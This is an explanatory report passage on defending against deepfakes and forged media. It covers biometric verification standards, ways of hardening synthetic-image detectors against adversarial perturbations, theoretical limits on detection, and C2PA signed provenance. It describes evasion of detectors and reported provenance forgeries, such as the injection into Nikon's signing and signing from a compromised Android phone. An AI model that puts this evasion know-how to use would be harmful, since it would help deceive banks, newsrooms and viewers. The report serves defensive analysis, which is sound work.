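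For a bank, the most useful finding may be about thresholds. The organisers measured the cost of a classifier's errors as:

cost = 1.9 × (share of authentic recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The weight of 1.9 follows from two assumptions: 5% of recordings are fake, and accepting a fake is ten times as serious as rejecting an authentic recording (0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9). The winning classifier's weighted error was only 0.075 with the best possible threshold, but 1.0 with the threshold that follows from these assumptions, about −0.64. That threshold is meant for scores that run below and above zero. The top systems' scores all lay between 0 and 1, so every recording cleared it, including every fake. The contest did not penalise this, but the winner would have given a bank no protection at that threshold. The third-placed classifier's weighted error rose only from 0.094 to 0.138.

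A second part of the contest tested complete voice checks against an attacker who injects fake speech directly into a telephone line. Adding a baseline anti-spoofing classifier to the organisers' speaker comparison lowered the error score, on a similar scale, only from 0.687 to 0.681. The best complete system reached 0.076. A bank can therefore buy an anti-spoofing component that adds almost no protection, and it would not discover this by testing the component on old attacks.

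### What the standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its requirements for federal online services in July 2025. The volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) on enrolling new users limits three error rates:

- The face comparison may match at most 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people.
- It may reject at most 1 in 100 genuine users.
- Fewer than 7% of impostor attacks on a remote check may succeed in tests with fakes shown to the camera.

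The limit for deliberate attacks is 700 times looser than the limit for accidental matches. A vendor that advertises only its false match rate therefore omits the more worrying number, the success rate of deliberate attacks. NIST warns in the volume on logging in that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation.

The revision also added controls for injection and forged media. Providers must look for signs of a virtual camera, an emulated device or a jailbroken or rooted phone. They must analyse all submitted media for manipulation, test the analysis on both forged and genuine media, and give the miss rates on request to organisations that rely on the check. An operator that rents its identity check should ask for those rates. During live video interviews, employees must request random actions, such as passing an object between the camera and the face. NIST recommends but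 does not require using a digital signature to verify that the phone's hardware is genuine. It acknowledges that liveness and live document checks cannot stop every such attack. The requirements on forged media don't mention adversarial perturbations, so an operator that wants to test for them must commission a separate test.

Some of the recommended fraud checks need no face classifier, such as recognising devices the provider has seen before and monitoring how often applications arrive. The Spanish suspect had 24 devices and more than 320 phone lines, many registered under stolen identities, perhaps because he expected such checks. The checks might still have linked some of his 38 attempts, since he had fewer devices than victims.

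For later logins, NIST allows a face check only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a secret key, and bans voice comparison. A system with adequate liveness detection may allow at most ten failed attempts in a row before it imposes delays. If 7% of attacks succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The real chance is probably lower because the same fake will often fail for the same reason each time, but a single-attempt figure still understates the risk. An attacker could also use up the attempts to lock the customer out, though the non-biometric alternative that NIST requires limits that harm.

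The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has a specification devoted to injection, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). It is provisional, with an initial life of three years. A laboratory that applies it injects fakes and also checks that genuine users can still get through. The specification does not cover masks, photographs or screens, which CEN leaves to a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 30107. A product that passes one test may fail the other, so a buyer needs both results.

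The specification is already mandatory for some companies. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* notes that ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for proving identity to trust services, now requires independent injection tests under CEN/TS 18099. Trust services include issuers of digital certificates, like the one the Spanish suspect targeted. An international standard is in preparation. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, specialists in biometrics and cybersecurity started from the European text and circulated a first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), that April.

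### Why a bank has options that a viewer lacks

A bank can confirm a returning customer's identity using a secret key that the customer's phone creates and stores at enrolment. At each login, the bank sends a fresh random number, the phone signs it with the key, and the bank verifies the signature. A perfect face swap cannot produce that signature, and a recording of an old signature is useless because the number has changed. The attacker has to take over the phone or persuade the bank to enrol a new one. Replacing a lost phone therefore needs checks as strict as the login itself, or the face check becomes the weak point again.

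For a payment request, an employee can hang up and call the customer on a number already on file. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* cites a $25 million transfer authorised after a video call with a deepfaked chief financial officer. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that fraudsters used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. Calling back can interrupt this kind of fraud even if nobody notices anything wrong with the face or voice, as long as the number did not come from the person making the request.

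These protections are much weaker when the customer is new. The bank has no key on file, and a fraudster with 320 phone lines can answer a call to any number they supply. The bank then has to rely on records that others already hold about the applicant. It can read the chip in a passport, which carries the issuing government's digital signature, or post a code to an address it has confirmed independently. NIST also requires providers to notify newly enrolled people at a confirmed address or phone number and tell them how to object. This notice could alert a victim if a fake landlord had copied their identity card.

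Someone watching a stranger's video has no previously registered key to check and can't ask the speaker to turn their head. The viewer may have only a compressed copy posted by someone who didn't film it. A journalist can sometimes trace the person who filmed the video and ask for the original file. Most viewers can't, so they have to judge the video from its content and any information about its origin that came with it.

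## Making a classifier harder to fool

Anyone who can judge a video only by its content depends on a classifier that attackers can study and probe. The classifier's operator can retrain it, filter its input or restrict access to it. Each of these measures stops some attacks, but also lowers accuracy, adds computing time or reduces openness. Their effectiveness against adaptive attacks, which attackers design with the defence in mind, is much less certain because researchers often test a new defence only against attacks that predate it.

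### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues set out the standard version as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attack formula. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the version of each image, within the budget, that gives the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even on those versions. For each batch of images, the trainer runs projected gradient descent against the current classifier, updates the parameters on the altered images, and repeats the process on the next batch with the updated classifier. Ten attack steps add ten gradient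 computations per batch, so training takes about 11 times as long.

The most encouraging figure comes from work published by Microsoft. Young and colleagues report that a black-box attack's success rate against a detector fell from 41% to 2% after the detector was trained on adversarial images. The footnote giving this figure does not describe the attack, its budget or how the training affected results on clean images. Young and colleagues claim only that such training will help prevent "less sophisticated attacks". They also cite outside research in which sophisticated attacks reduced the share of deepfakes detected to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%.

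*Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* concludes that adversarial training works in other fields but cannot be applied directly to detectors of synthetic images. Mavali and colleagues point out that an object classifier separates cats from dogs by differences that mean something to a person, while a detector often relies on faint traces left by the generator. This is a likely reason for the problem, because adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore anything an attacker could erase within the budget. If a generator's trace changes each colour value by 3/255 and the budget is 8/255, the training may teach the detector to ignore its best evidence.

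Both findings can be true, because a detector may learn to recognise the marks of one family of attacks, and so label images altered by them correctly, without resisting attacks in general. A fair test would therefore use an attack the detector was not trained on.

An attack's success rate alone may not show what adversarial training achieved. In *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (2023), an attack on a watermark detector succeeded as often after adversarial training as before, but it needed larger changes, though still small enough to preserve the image's quality. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) found that adversarial training made detectors of AI-written text resistant to surface noise but failed against semantic attacks, which reword the text.

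A variant that needs less compute replaces the inner maximum with a short list of ordinary edits. Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025), in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, try several edits on each training image, such as recompressing it or removing its grain and adding new grain, and train on whichever edit raises the loss most. They report that the detector ranks fakes above real images almost perfectly under such edits, and that regraining is the hardest to withstand. Their stress tests apply similar edits to existing datasets, which closely matches what a harasser with a phone app could do. An adaptive attacker, however, would optimise a perturbation against the detector.

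### Robust pretrained features

Many detectors consist of a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features and a small classifier that uses those features to label the image. An operator can make such a detector more robust by replacing the pretrained network and retraining only the classifier. Mavali and colleagues did this with UnivFD, which normally uses CLIP features. They substituted RobustCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned so that an attacked image gets nearly the same features as the original. That fine-tuning needs no labels, and Mavali and colleagues did not have to repeat it because RobustCLIP's developers had already done it.

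Mavali and colleagues tested two versions, fine-tuned with budgets of 2/255 (R2) and 4/255 (R4), against their strongest attack at 8/255. The table gives ROC AUC averaged over their three image collections.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, medium degradation | Attacked, high degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.557 |
| UnivFD with R2 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.788 | 0.738 |
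| UnivFD with R4 | 0.844 | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.746 |

An attack that reduced the ordinary detector's score to zero left the two defended detectors at 0.690 and 0.757. That is a large gain for little work, but under attack even the better one rates a random real picture as more likely to be fake than a random fake about a quarter of the time.

The experiment used the same transfer attack as the earlier ones, prepared on substitute detectors with ordinary features. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new features differing from those of the substitutes. RobustCLIP is public, so an attacker who suspected its use could add it to the substitutes. Mavali and colleagues call their experiment a preliminary showcase and do not present it as the best available defence.

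### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several classifiers, which can widen the range of fakes it catches. Kim and colleagues paired two specialized classifiers for their contest entry. One had a ROC AUC of 0.995 on fully generated faces but only 0.562 on manipulated ones, while the other scored 0.724 on generated faces and 0.810 on manipulated ones.

Ensembles give less protection against attack than their size suggests, because an attacker can target all the members at once, as Kim and colleagues did with 12 detectors. *RAID* explains that attacking a varied set of detectors encourages perturbations that exploit weaknesses the detectors share. Adding a member with the same pretrained network as the others therefore adds little protection.

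The rule for combining an ensemble's members also matters. If the ensemble flags a picture whenever any member does, an attacker must fool every member to get a fake through but only one to make an authentic picture look fake. This rule also increases ordinary false alarms, since five members that each wrongly flag 5% of authentic pictures independently would together flag about 23%. A majority vote reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier, so a newsroom and a platform might reasonably choose different rules for the same detectors.

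### Purifying the input

Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier, by blurring the picture, compressing it, or adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. This suits an object classifier, because a cat is still recognizable in a blurred picture. It is riskier for a detector of AI-generated images, because the filter may remove the generator's traces along with the attack. Fatima and colleagues describe studies that, for this reason, use diffusion purification as an attack.

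Some defenders instead make several copies of the picture, apply small random changes to each, such as resizing it or shifting its brightness, and average the scores. Fatima and colleagues cite earlier work on general image classifiers where the best of these methods blocked about 90% of strong black-box attacks and 60% of attacks by someone with partial knowledge of the system. An adaptive attacker can apply similar random changes while computing the perturbation, as Kim and colleagues did in their contest attack.

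A filter can also help to expose an attack without correcting the label. If light filtering changes a picture's score sharply, someone may have tuned the picture to the detector. Kim and colleagues tried three versions of this idea, and their failures are as useful as their success:

- They measured how cropping a picture shifted the scores of eight detectors. The shifts separated attacked from clean pictures with a ROC AUC of 0.981. On the contest's own images, however, the method wrongly flagged 87% of those with an estimated JPEG quality below 50.
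- They looked for unusual internal features in one detector. The test was perfect on a pilot set of 100 pictures per category, then caught none of the 1,002 pictures that they themselves had attacked when they ran it on the full contest set.
- They replaced each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood and measured how far the raw score moved. With a detector called EFFORT, this gave a ROC AUC of 0.98 on their own attacked pictures and 0.81 to 0.89 on other attacks.

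Compression weakens even the third version. At JPEG quality 80 the figures fell to 0.79 and 0.58 to 0.72, and at quality 70 or below no filter Kim and colleagues tried gave a usable signal. A platform would have to run the check on the original upload, before compressing it. An attacker could still save the file at quality 60 before uploading it, if the perturbation survives that. Kim and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the filter check, and they warn that a picture crafted against EFFORT could plausibly evade both the detector and the check.

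*Modeling the Attack* applies a similar idea to text. Its system rewrites the input into a standard form, measures how much the text changed, and passes that measurement to the classifier as extra evidence. The paper reports that this method is significantly more resilient than adversarial training.

### Random smoothing and its guarantee

Random smoothing is the one defence here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies each copy and reports the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, where p is above one half, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

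R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the formula measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of its squared components. The guarantee is that no attack within the radius, including an adaptive one, can change the label, though the label may still be incorrect.

For a detector of synthetic images, the radius is small. With σ = 0.25, about 64 of the 255 brightness levels, and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. On an image with 150,528 colour values, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a size of 12.2, and one that changes every value by a single level has a size of 1.5. Both exceed R. The guarantee would cover the attack in which Carlini and Farid flipped the lowest bits of 1% of the pixels, which has a size of at most 0.15.

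The operator also has to estimate p. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes about 690 noisy copies that all receive the same label, so the detector has to run hundreds of times on each picture. A bigger problem is that noise of 64 levels would hide most generator traces, and a detector that can no longer pick them up will not give consistent answers. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) proves an upper limit on the ROC AUC of any detector that works on noisy images. More noise widens the guaranteed radius for a given p but lowers this limit.

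### Limits on access

Operators can also restrict what an attacker learns from the detector. Young and colleagues recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries, and returning a label without a confidence score. They stress vetting users because an attacker could otherwise get around the query limit by opening several accounts.

These limits hinder query attacks without reducing accuracy, though an attacker can still learn from labels alone. They do not stop transfer attacks.

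A rate limit helps most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If 3% of transferred pictures get past a detector and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 26% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred. Allowing ten checks a day per account therefore slows an attacker with one account considerably, but does little against someone with 50.

Platforms cannot vet everyone who uploads a picture, and uploaders can infer the classifier's label from whether a post stays up. To make this harder, platforms can delay the decision or combine it with other checks, as Facebook does with spam. A detection service can vet its users, but this excludes people outside the trusted group. A local reporter without access cannot use the tool or check its maker's claims.

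### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive test gives the tester full access to the defended system, and the attack takes the defence into account. When computing the perturbation, the tester simulates any compression or random changes that the system applies. If the system also checks for attacked pictures, the attack has to minimise that check's score too.

Testers also have to rule out gradient masking, in which a classifier gives an attacker useless gradients but remains just as easy to fool by other methods. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* found that many detectors depend on gradient masking to resist transferred attacks, and that starting the attack from a random point gets past it. Testers should suspect masking if a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker does. They should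 also suspect it if an attack keeps failing as the allowed change to the image grows, because an attacker with no limit could turn the fake into a real photograph.

In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) avoid adversarial training, partly because an attacker can respond by training a substitute model the same way. Instead, they add several kinds of evidence to existing detectors, including the kurtosis of an image's frequency components, which measures how often extreme values occur. This raised the accuracy of the D³ detector from 81.9% to 97.15% on one published set of attacked images.

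The attack in that set changes a picture's content, for example by adding a smile, and adds no noise. On *RAID*, whose images carry noise-like perturbations, the defence raised the detector's average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fakes above real images) only from 0.857 to 0.8725. Shahjahan and colleagues consider such attacks a lesser threat because they visibly degrade the picture. Neither test was adaptive, since both sets of images existed before the defence. The researchers attribute the gain to current attacks leaving kurtosis "largely unconstrained", but a future attacker could use that explanation to decide what to constrain. Training the full version of the defence took more than two weeks on one high-end processor.

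In *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares local textures with the texture of the whole image. It caught 88.1% of fakes under black-box attacks and 81.6% at the largest perturbation, 15.3 points more than the best competing detector. They call these "adaptive evasion attacks" in the introduction, but their threat model allows the attacker no queries and excludes white-box and fully adaptive attacks. A buyer should rely on the threat model's narrower description.

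Transfer tests like these are still worth running because, as *RAID* notes, a detector that fails under strong transferred attacks is unlikely to withstand more powerful ones.

### The limit set by overlapping distributions

Every defence so far assumes that synthetic and authentic media differ in some way a detector could find. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens as that difference shrinks. They measure it by total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of items. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

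The items a detector flags form such a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The curve whose area is the ROC AUC therefore never rises more than TV above the diagonal, which leaves an empty triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area from 1 gives the bound:

ROC AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

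At TV = 0.2, the best possible ROC AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

| TV | Highest possible ROC AUC | Most fakes caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters more to most operators. To catch 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging only 1% of authentic items, a detector needs a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89, which means the distributions of fake and authentic media can overlap very little.

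The bound holds for any two distributions and any detector. The pessimistic forecast also assumes that better generators keep reducing TV. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with experiments on a toy language and on several sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. In both, the estimated distance fell as the models grew. For GPT-2, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups to make the calculation feasible. This grouping can hide differences but not create them, so the true distances may be much larger than the estimates. Nobody can yet measure TV for realistic text or photographs.

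The bound also applies to a single item. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that an investigator can often collect many items from one source, such as the posts of a suspected bot. The distance between two collections grows towards 1 as the collections get larger. To reach a ROC AUC of A when single items differ by TV = δ, the best detector needs a number of independent samples on the order of:

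(1/δ²) · ln(1/(1 − A))

For δ = 0.2 and A = 0.9, the number of samples needed is about 58 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. If δ is ten times smaller, a hundred times as many samples are needed. The argument applies well to bot accounts that post only machine-written text, and less well to accounts that mix human and machine posts. It does not help an editor who has only one photograph to check.

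For images, the dispute is over whether a gap between real and generated images will remain. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) assumes the point in dispute by adopting a hypothesis that guarantees a gap. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) raises a different complication, that human writing is not a single distribution. A developer can sample an AI system's output at will but cannot sample every group of writers, so a detector with a low average false positive rate may still often misclassify one group's writing as AI-generated.

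Current detectors are far from the limit. In the test by Mavali and colleagues, Hive caught 96% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of photographs when the pictures were clean. TV is at least the difference between those rates, so it was about 0.95 or more for the kinds of pictures tested, allowing for the small sample. At that TV, the bound permits a ROC AUC of almost 1. Hive's errors under attack therefore came from how it separates real pictures from synthetic ones, not from a lack of difference between them, and better training could in principle reduce those errors. The bound is a reason not to base a ten-year plan on detectors, but it is not a reason to accept a poor detector now.

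### Choosing a defence, and when to abstain

An operator should start with access limits, because they don't change the classifier's accuracy, and then train the classifier on the ordinary edits in its incident records. Robust features are a sensible next step for a detector that already uses CLIP. Adversarial training is worth the expense mainly for an operator that can repeat it as attacks change and can measure its effect on accuracy with clean pictures. Random smoothing isn't currently practical for detecting synthetic images.

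The amount of clean accuracy to give up should depend on how often attacks occur. Based on figures from Mavali and colleagues, if every error counts equally, switching to the R2 features is worthwhile once about 4% of pictures carry an attack like the one they tested. R4 is better than R2 only above about 37%. A newsroom might switch at a much lower rate, because one successful attack on a major story could harm it more than many routine errors.

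A detector can abstain when the score lies between two thresholds, which is sometimes better than giving a verdict. With the six example scores from the beginning, a threshold of 0.5 mislabels one fake. Abstaining between 0.35 and 0.5 leaves two pictures undecided and labels the other four correctly. Fatima and colleagues recommend reporting this trade-off as a curve, with the share of pictures that receive a verdict on one axis and the error rate among them on the other.

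Abstaining when the score falls in a middle band handles inputs the detector is unsure about, but a capable attacker aims for a confident error, with a score well outside that band. The detector therefore needs reasons to abstain that don't depend on its score. It could abstain when compression is heavier than anything in its tests, when ensemble members strongly disagree, or when a filter check suggests tampering.

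Abstention is useful only if something else can settle the case. An editor can call the source, and a bank can ask the customer to visit a branch. On a platform that receives a million pictures a day, abstaining on 1% would send 10,000 a day to human review, which would take about 33 people reviewing 300 each. Operators should also watch for sudden rises in abstentions about one person or event, because an attacker who wants to discredit a genuine photograph may need only to stop the detector from confirming it.

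## Adding signed provenance

When a detector abstains, an editor can look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the picture looks, such as its provenance. Provenance is a file's recorded history, including who or what created it and who has edited it. If a camera or publisher signs that record cryptographically, software can identify the signer and establish exactly whether the file has changed since it was signed. The editor still has to decide how far to trust the signer.

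The main open standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. A C2PA manifest is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, and apps show it to users as Content Credentials.

### How a camera signs a photograph

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a C2PA-enabled camera. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, uses much the same example. The camera goes through these steps:

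1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model. As C2PA (2025) explains, every manifest needs at least two: a list of actions such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding.
2. For the hard binding, it computes a cryptographic hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest itself. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits.
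3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a short record called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone who can use the private key can make one.
5. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular signer, such as a camera or an app.
6. If it has a connection, it gets a signed time-stamp from an independent server. It then embeds the whole manifest in the image file.

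A newsroom's validator hashes the picture and the assertions again, compares the results with the stored hashes and checks the signature. It then checks the certificate against the trust list, a public list of the certificate authorities that C2PA accepts. Without such a list, a valid signature would mean little, because anyone can create a key and issue themselves a certificate in the name of a famous newspaper. According to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*, the International Press Telecommunications Council maintains a separate list of verified news publishers.

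A manifest without a time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. A photographer who worked offline can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid.

Two valid signatures can deserve very different amounts of trust, because one signer may keep its key in a guarded data centre and another on a laptop. C2PA's conformance programme therefore sets assurance levels for products that sign media, based on how well they protect their keys and the data they sign. The certificate authority records each product's level in its certificate. But Young and colleagues found no guidance yet on how the level should affect what viewers see, so each platform may handle it differently.

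### What happens when someone changes the file

The table follows the flood photograph through five events and adds a forgery for comparison.

| Event | What the validator finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file | All hashes match, and the signer is on the trust list | Valid |
| Someone changes one pixel by one level | The picture no longer matches its hash | Rejected |
| Someone changes the date in an assertion | The assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim | Rejected |
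| An app strips the manifest | Nothing to check | No result |
| An editor brightens the picture in software that signs edits | The new manifest matches and lists the original as its source | Valid, with the edit on record |
| A forger gets a trusted device to sign an AI picture as a photograph | Everything matches | Valid, but false |

A forger who changes the date could also update its hash in the claim, but then the signature on the claim would fail.

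A rejection shows that the copy differs from the signed file, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. A messaging app that resaves the picture causes the same mismatch as a forger who adds a body to it. The editor should then ask for the original file.

After a signed edit, a viewer has to trust the editing software as well as the camera. The new file doesn't contain the original pixels, so nobody can recompute the camera's hash from it. A validator that follows C2PA's specification can still check the camera's signature, but it relies on the editing software to have checked the original picture against its hash. One of Apple's (2026) main criticisms of C2PA is that a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt the record without the viewer being able to detect it.

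The forged picture in the last row passes because validation does not check whether an assertion is true. C2PA acknowledges this, and Young and colleagues stress that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true".

### Why perturbations do not break a signature

An attacker can use small perturbations to steer a classifier's score or a perceptual hash, but has no similar signal to guide changes to a cryptographic hash. Changing one pixel by one level flips about half of the 256 bits in no useful pattern, and the match fails whether one bit is wrong or 128 are.

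An attacker would have to use trial and error to find a different picture with exactly the same hash before they could put it under the photographer's signature. Testing a billion billion pictures a second for the age of the universe would give them a chance of about 4 in 10⁴² of finding one.

The same strictness makes sabotage easy, because anyone can change one pixel of a genuine photograph and circulate a copy that fails validation. This does less harm than fooling a detector, since the validator doesn't label the copy synthetic and the original still passes. Photographers should therefore keep their originals.

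### Cameras that signed pictures they never took

A forger who can't break a signature can try to get a genuine device to sign a fake. As with a bank's selfie check, the forger can bypass the lens (an injection attack) or put a fake in front of it (a presentation attack).

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a problem on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a flaw in one of the camera's shooting modes and used it for an injection attack, making the camera sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued.

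The revocation had less effect than it should have. Cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. The available validation tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so they kept accepting Horshack's forgeries unless someone turned the check on. C2PA recommends including a certificate's revocation status in the manifest, but the device needs a connection to fetch it. An operator should therefore find out whether its validator checks for revocation, ideally by testing it with a file signed with a revoked certificate.

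Revocation also hurt Nikon's honest customers. Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing photographs could no longer serve as proof of provenance. A photographer who had covered a protest that week with a signing camera would have lost that proof for her pictures.

The Android case is more serious because it involves phones and a product that held the highest assurance level C2PA has defined. In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that a public C2PA validator accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. YouTube also labelled one of his videos "captured with a camera", though no camera had filmed it. Buchanan (2026) writes in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that he had reported the underlying problems at least 90 days earlier, and that Google apparently removed the YouTube label on the day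 he published. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have issued a formal reply.

The demonstration worked without breaking the cryptography or extracting the key from the phone's secure chip, because someone who controls the phone's software can have the chip sign whatever they like. Young and colleagues had described this weakness in January, writing that hardware can stop an attacker from copying a key but does much less to stop unauthorised software from using it. They considered the problem hardest on PCs, whose owners can alter any program, and relatively manageable on phones, which can report whether anyone has tampered with the operating system. Buchanan's forgery is strong evidence that they were too optimistic about phones, because these reports do not reliably reveal when someone has taken over a phone through a security flaw.

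Buchanan goes further and concludes that C2PA on Android is broken in a way that nobody can realistically patch. That may be too strong, since by his own account a security update stopped his original attack on one Samsung model. However, he argues convincingly that governments and phone-forensics companies stockpile unpublished flaws, and those are the organisations with most to gain from a forged photograph. A signature from a phone is still reasonable evidence in an insurance claim for a dented car, but it shouldn't by itself settle a dispute over an air strike, where one side is a state.

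Someone who controls the signing can also mislead viewers about when an image was made. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, shows a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a valid time-stamp from hours before the draw. The time-stamp server worked correctly, but the C2PA standard lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash, partly because some formats contain checksums that change when the manifest is added. Buchanan signed a manifest whose hash covered none of the picture, then edited in the numbers later. No validation tool he could find flagged anything unusual.

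Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification appears to require validators to reject such a file, since the range reserved for the manifest may contain only the manifest and padding. If so, the tools weren't enforcing the rule. For other omitted ranges, the specification requires only an informational notice, which a simple display might not show. Buchanan wants the standard to list exactly which parts of each file format a signer may omit. In the meantime, a newsroom could treat any unexpected omission as a reason for human review.

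Keys and certificates can also fail in more ordinary ways. In one scenario from Young and colleagues, an attacker signs a fake with a certificate stolen from someone's device. The validator can reject the fake only if somebody has noticed and reported the theft and the trust data is up to date.

### Signing inside the sensor

In September 2026, Apple launched the iPhone 18 Pro with Reference Image, an optional camera mode meant to prevent tampering before an image is signed. The camera sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system receives it, so someone who takes over the operating system can block or delete a picture but shouldn't be able to substitute another one.

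Raw sensor data isn't yet a viewable picture. If the user wants one, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check it, apply the minimum processing and sign the result. Apple says that nobody, including its own staff, can see the image during this step.

Apple also doesn't rely on the phone's clock. The phone fetches a signed time-stamp about every 15 minutes on average and another after taking a photograph, so the picture must have been taken between the two. If a phone fetched its last time-stamp at 8:55, took a picture at 11:00 and next had a connection at 17:00, Apple could prove only that it was taken between 8:55 and 17:00. That would still expose an old photograph passed off as today's, but it might not show whether a picture was taken before or after an explosion at noon.

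Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the feature the most reliable capture method yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality. Gregory works at WITNESS, a human rights group that has built its own tools for verifiable photography, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Nobody has yet published an independent attack on Apple's system like those on Nikon's and Google's, so the evidence for its security still comes mainly from Apple's description.

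Signing in the sensor does not stop a presentation attack. If a forger photographs a very good screen or print, the sensor produces a valid signature for that photo. Before the launch, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control over its hardware might push attackers towards this method. Apple uses a private AI model to score whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of its sensors, and can revoke all of a sensor's images if they drift too far from those characteristics. But Gregory points out that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the model looks for pictures of screens. Any such check would also be a classifier, with the same weaknesses as other classifiers.

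A staged scene is even harder to detect. If actors lie down in a real street and a photographer signs the unedited picture, every assertion in the manifest is accurate. Only reporting can expose the deception, for example by finding a witness or asking for the frames taken just before and after.

### Credentials lost before the picture reaches a viewer

An authentic, properly signed photograph can still reach viewers without its manifest. Many platforms resize and compress uploads, so the picture no longer matches the hash in its old manifest. To preserve the history, a platform has to validate the upload, list it as the source in a new manifest and sign that manifest itself, which takes more effort than discarding the metadata. Young and colleagues urge platforms to let users download the full manifest and to consider signing their own changes. They describe the ways platforms currently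 display provenance as "vastly different".

A newsroom or agency can measure the losses on the platforms it uses with one signed test picture:

- Upload it through both the website and the app, because they may process files differently.
- Download it from another account, look for a manifest and validate it.
- Record what an ordinary viewer sees without searching for it.
- Repeat the test with an edited picture, and again after the platform changes its app.

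A platform can keep a manifest without showing it clearly to users. Google Messages began displaying Content Credentials on Android in 2026, but users have to press and hold the picture, tap "Info" and look for a section called "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). Many people will never do that. YouTube's label is easier to understand, but in Buchanan's test it presented a forged manifest's claims as fact.

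Closed workflows avoid most of this loss. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that covers two professional camera models. It issues certificates, adds trusted time-stamps and verifies a picture's history. Signed provenance is probably most useful today to picture desks that receive files directly from their own photographers, because they can check the files before they reach any platform.

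California law will soon require larger changes. From January 2027, according to Young and colleagues, large platforms must detect provenance data in a standard format, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must give users the option to add it. Young and colleagues worry that the wording also covers older metadata formats such as EXIF, which is unsigned, so anyone can edit it. If a platform displayed an EXIF date beside a signed one, users could trust a forged date just as much. For files that still lose their manifests, C2PA's security guidance points to online repositories, where a watermark in the picture can help someone find the lost record.

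### People who cannot sign safely

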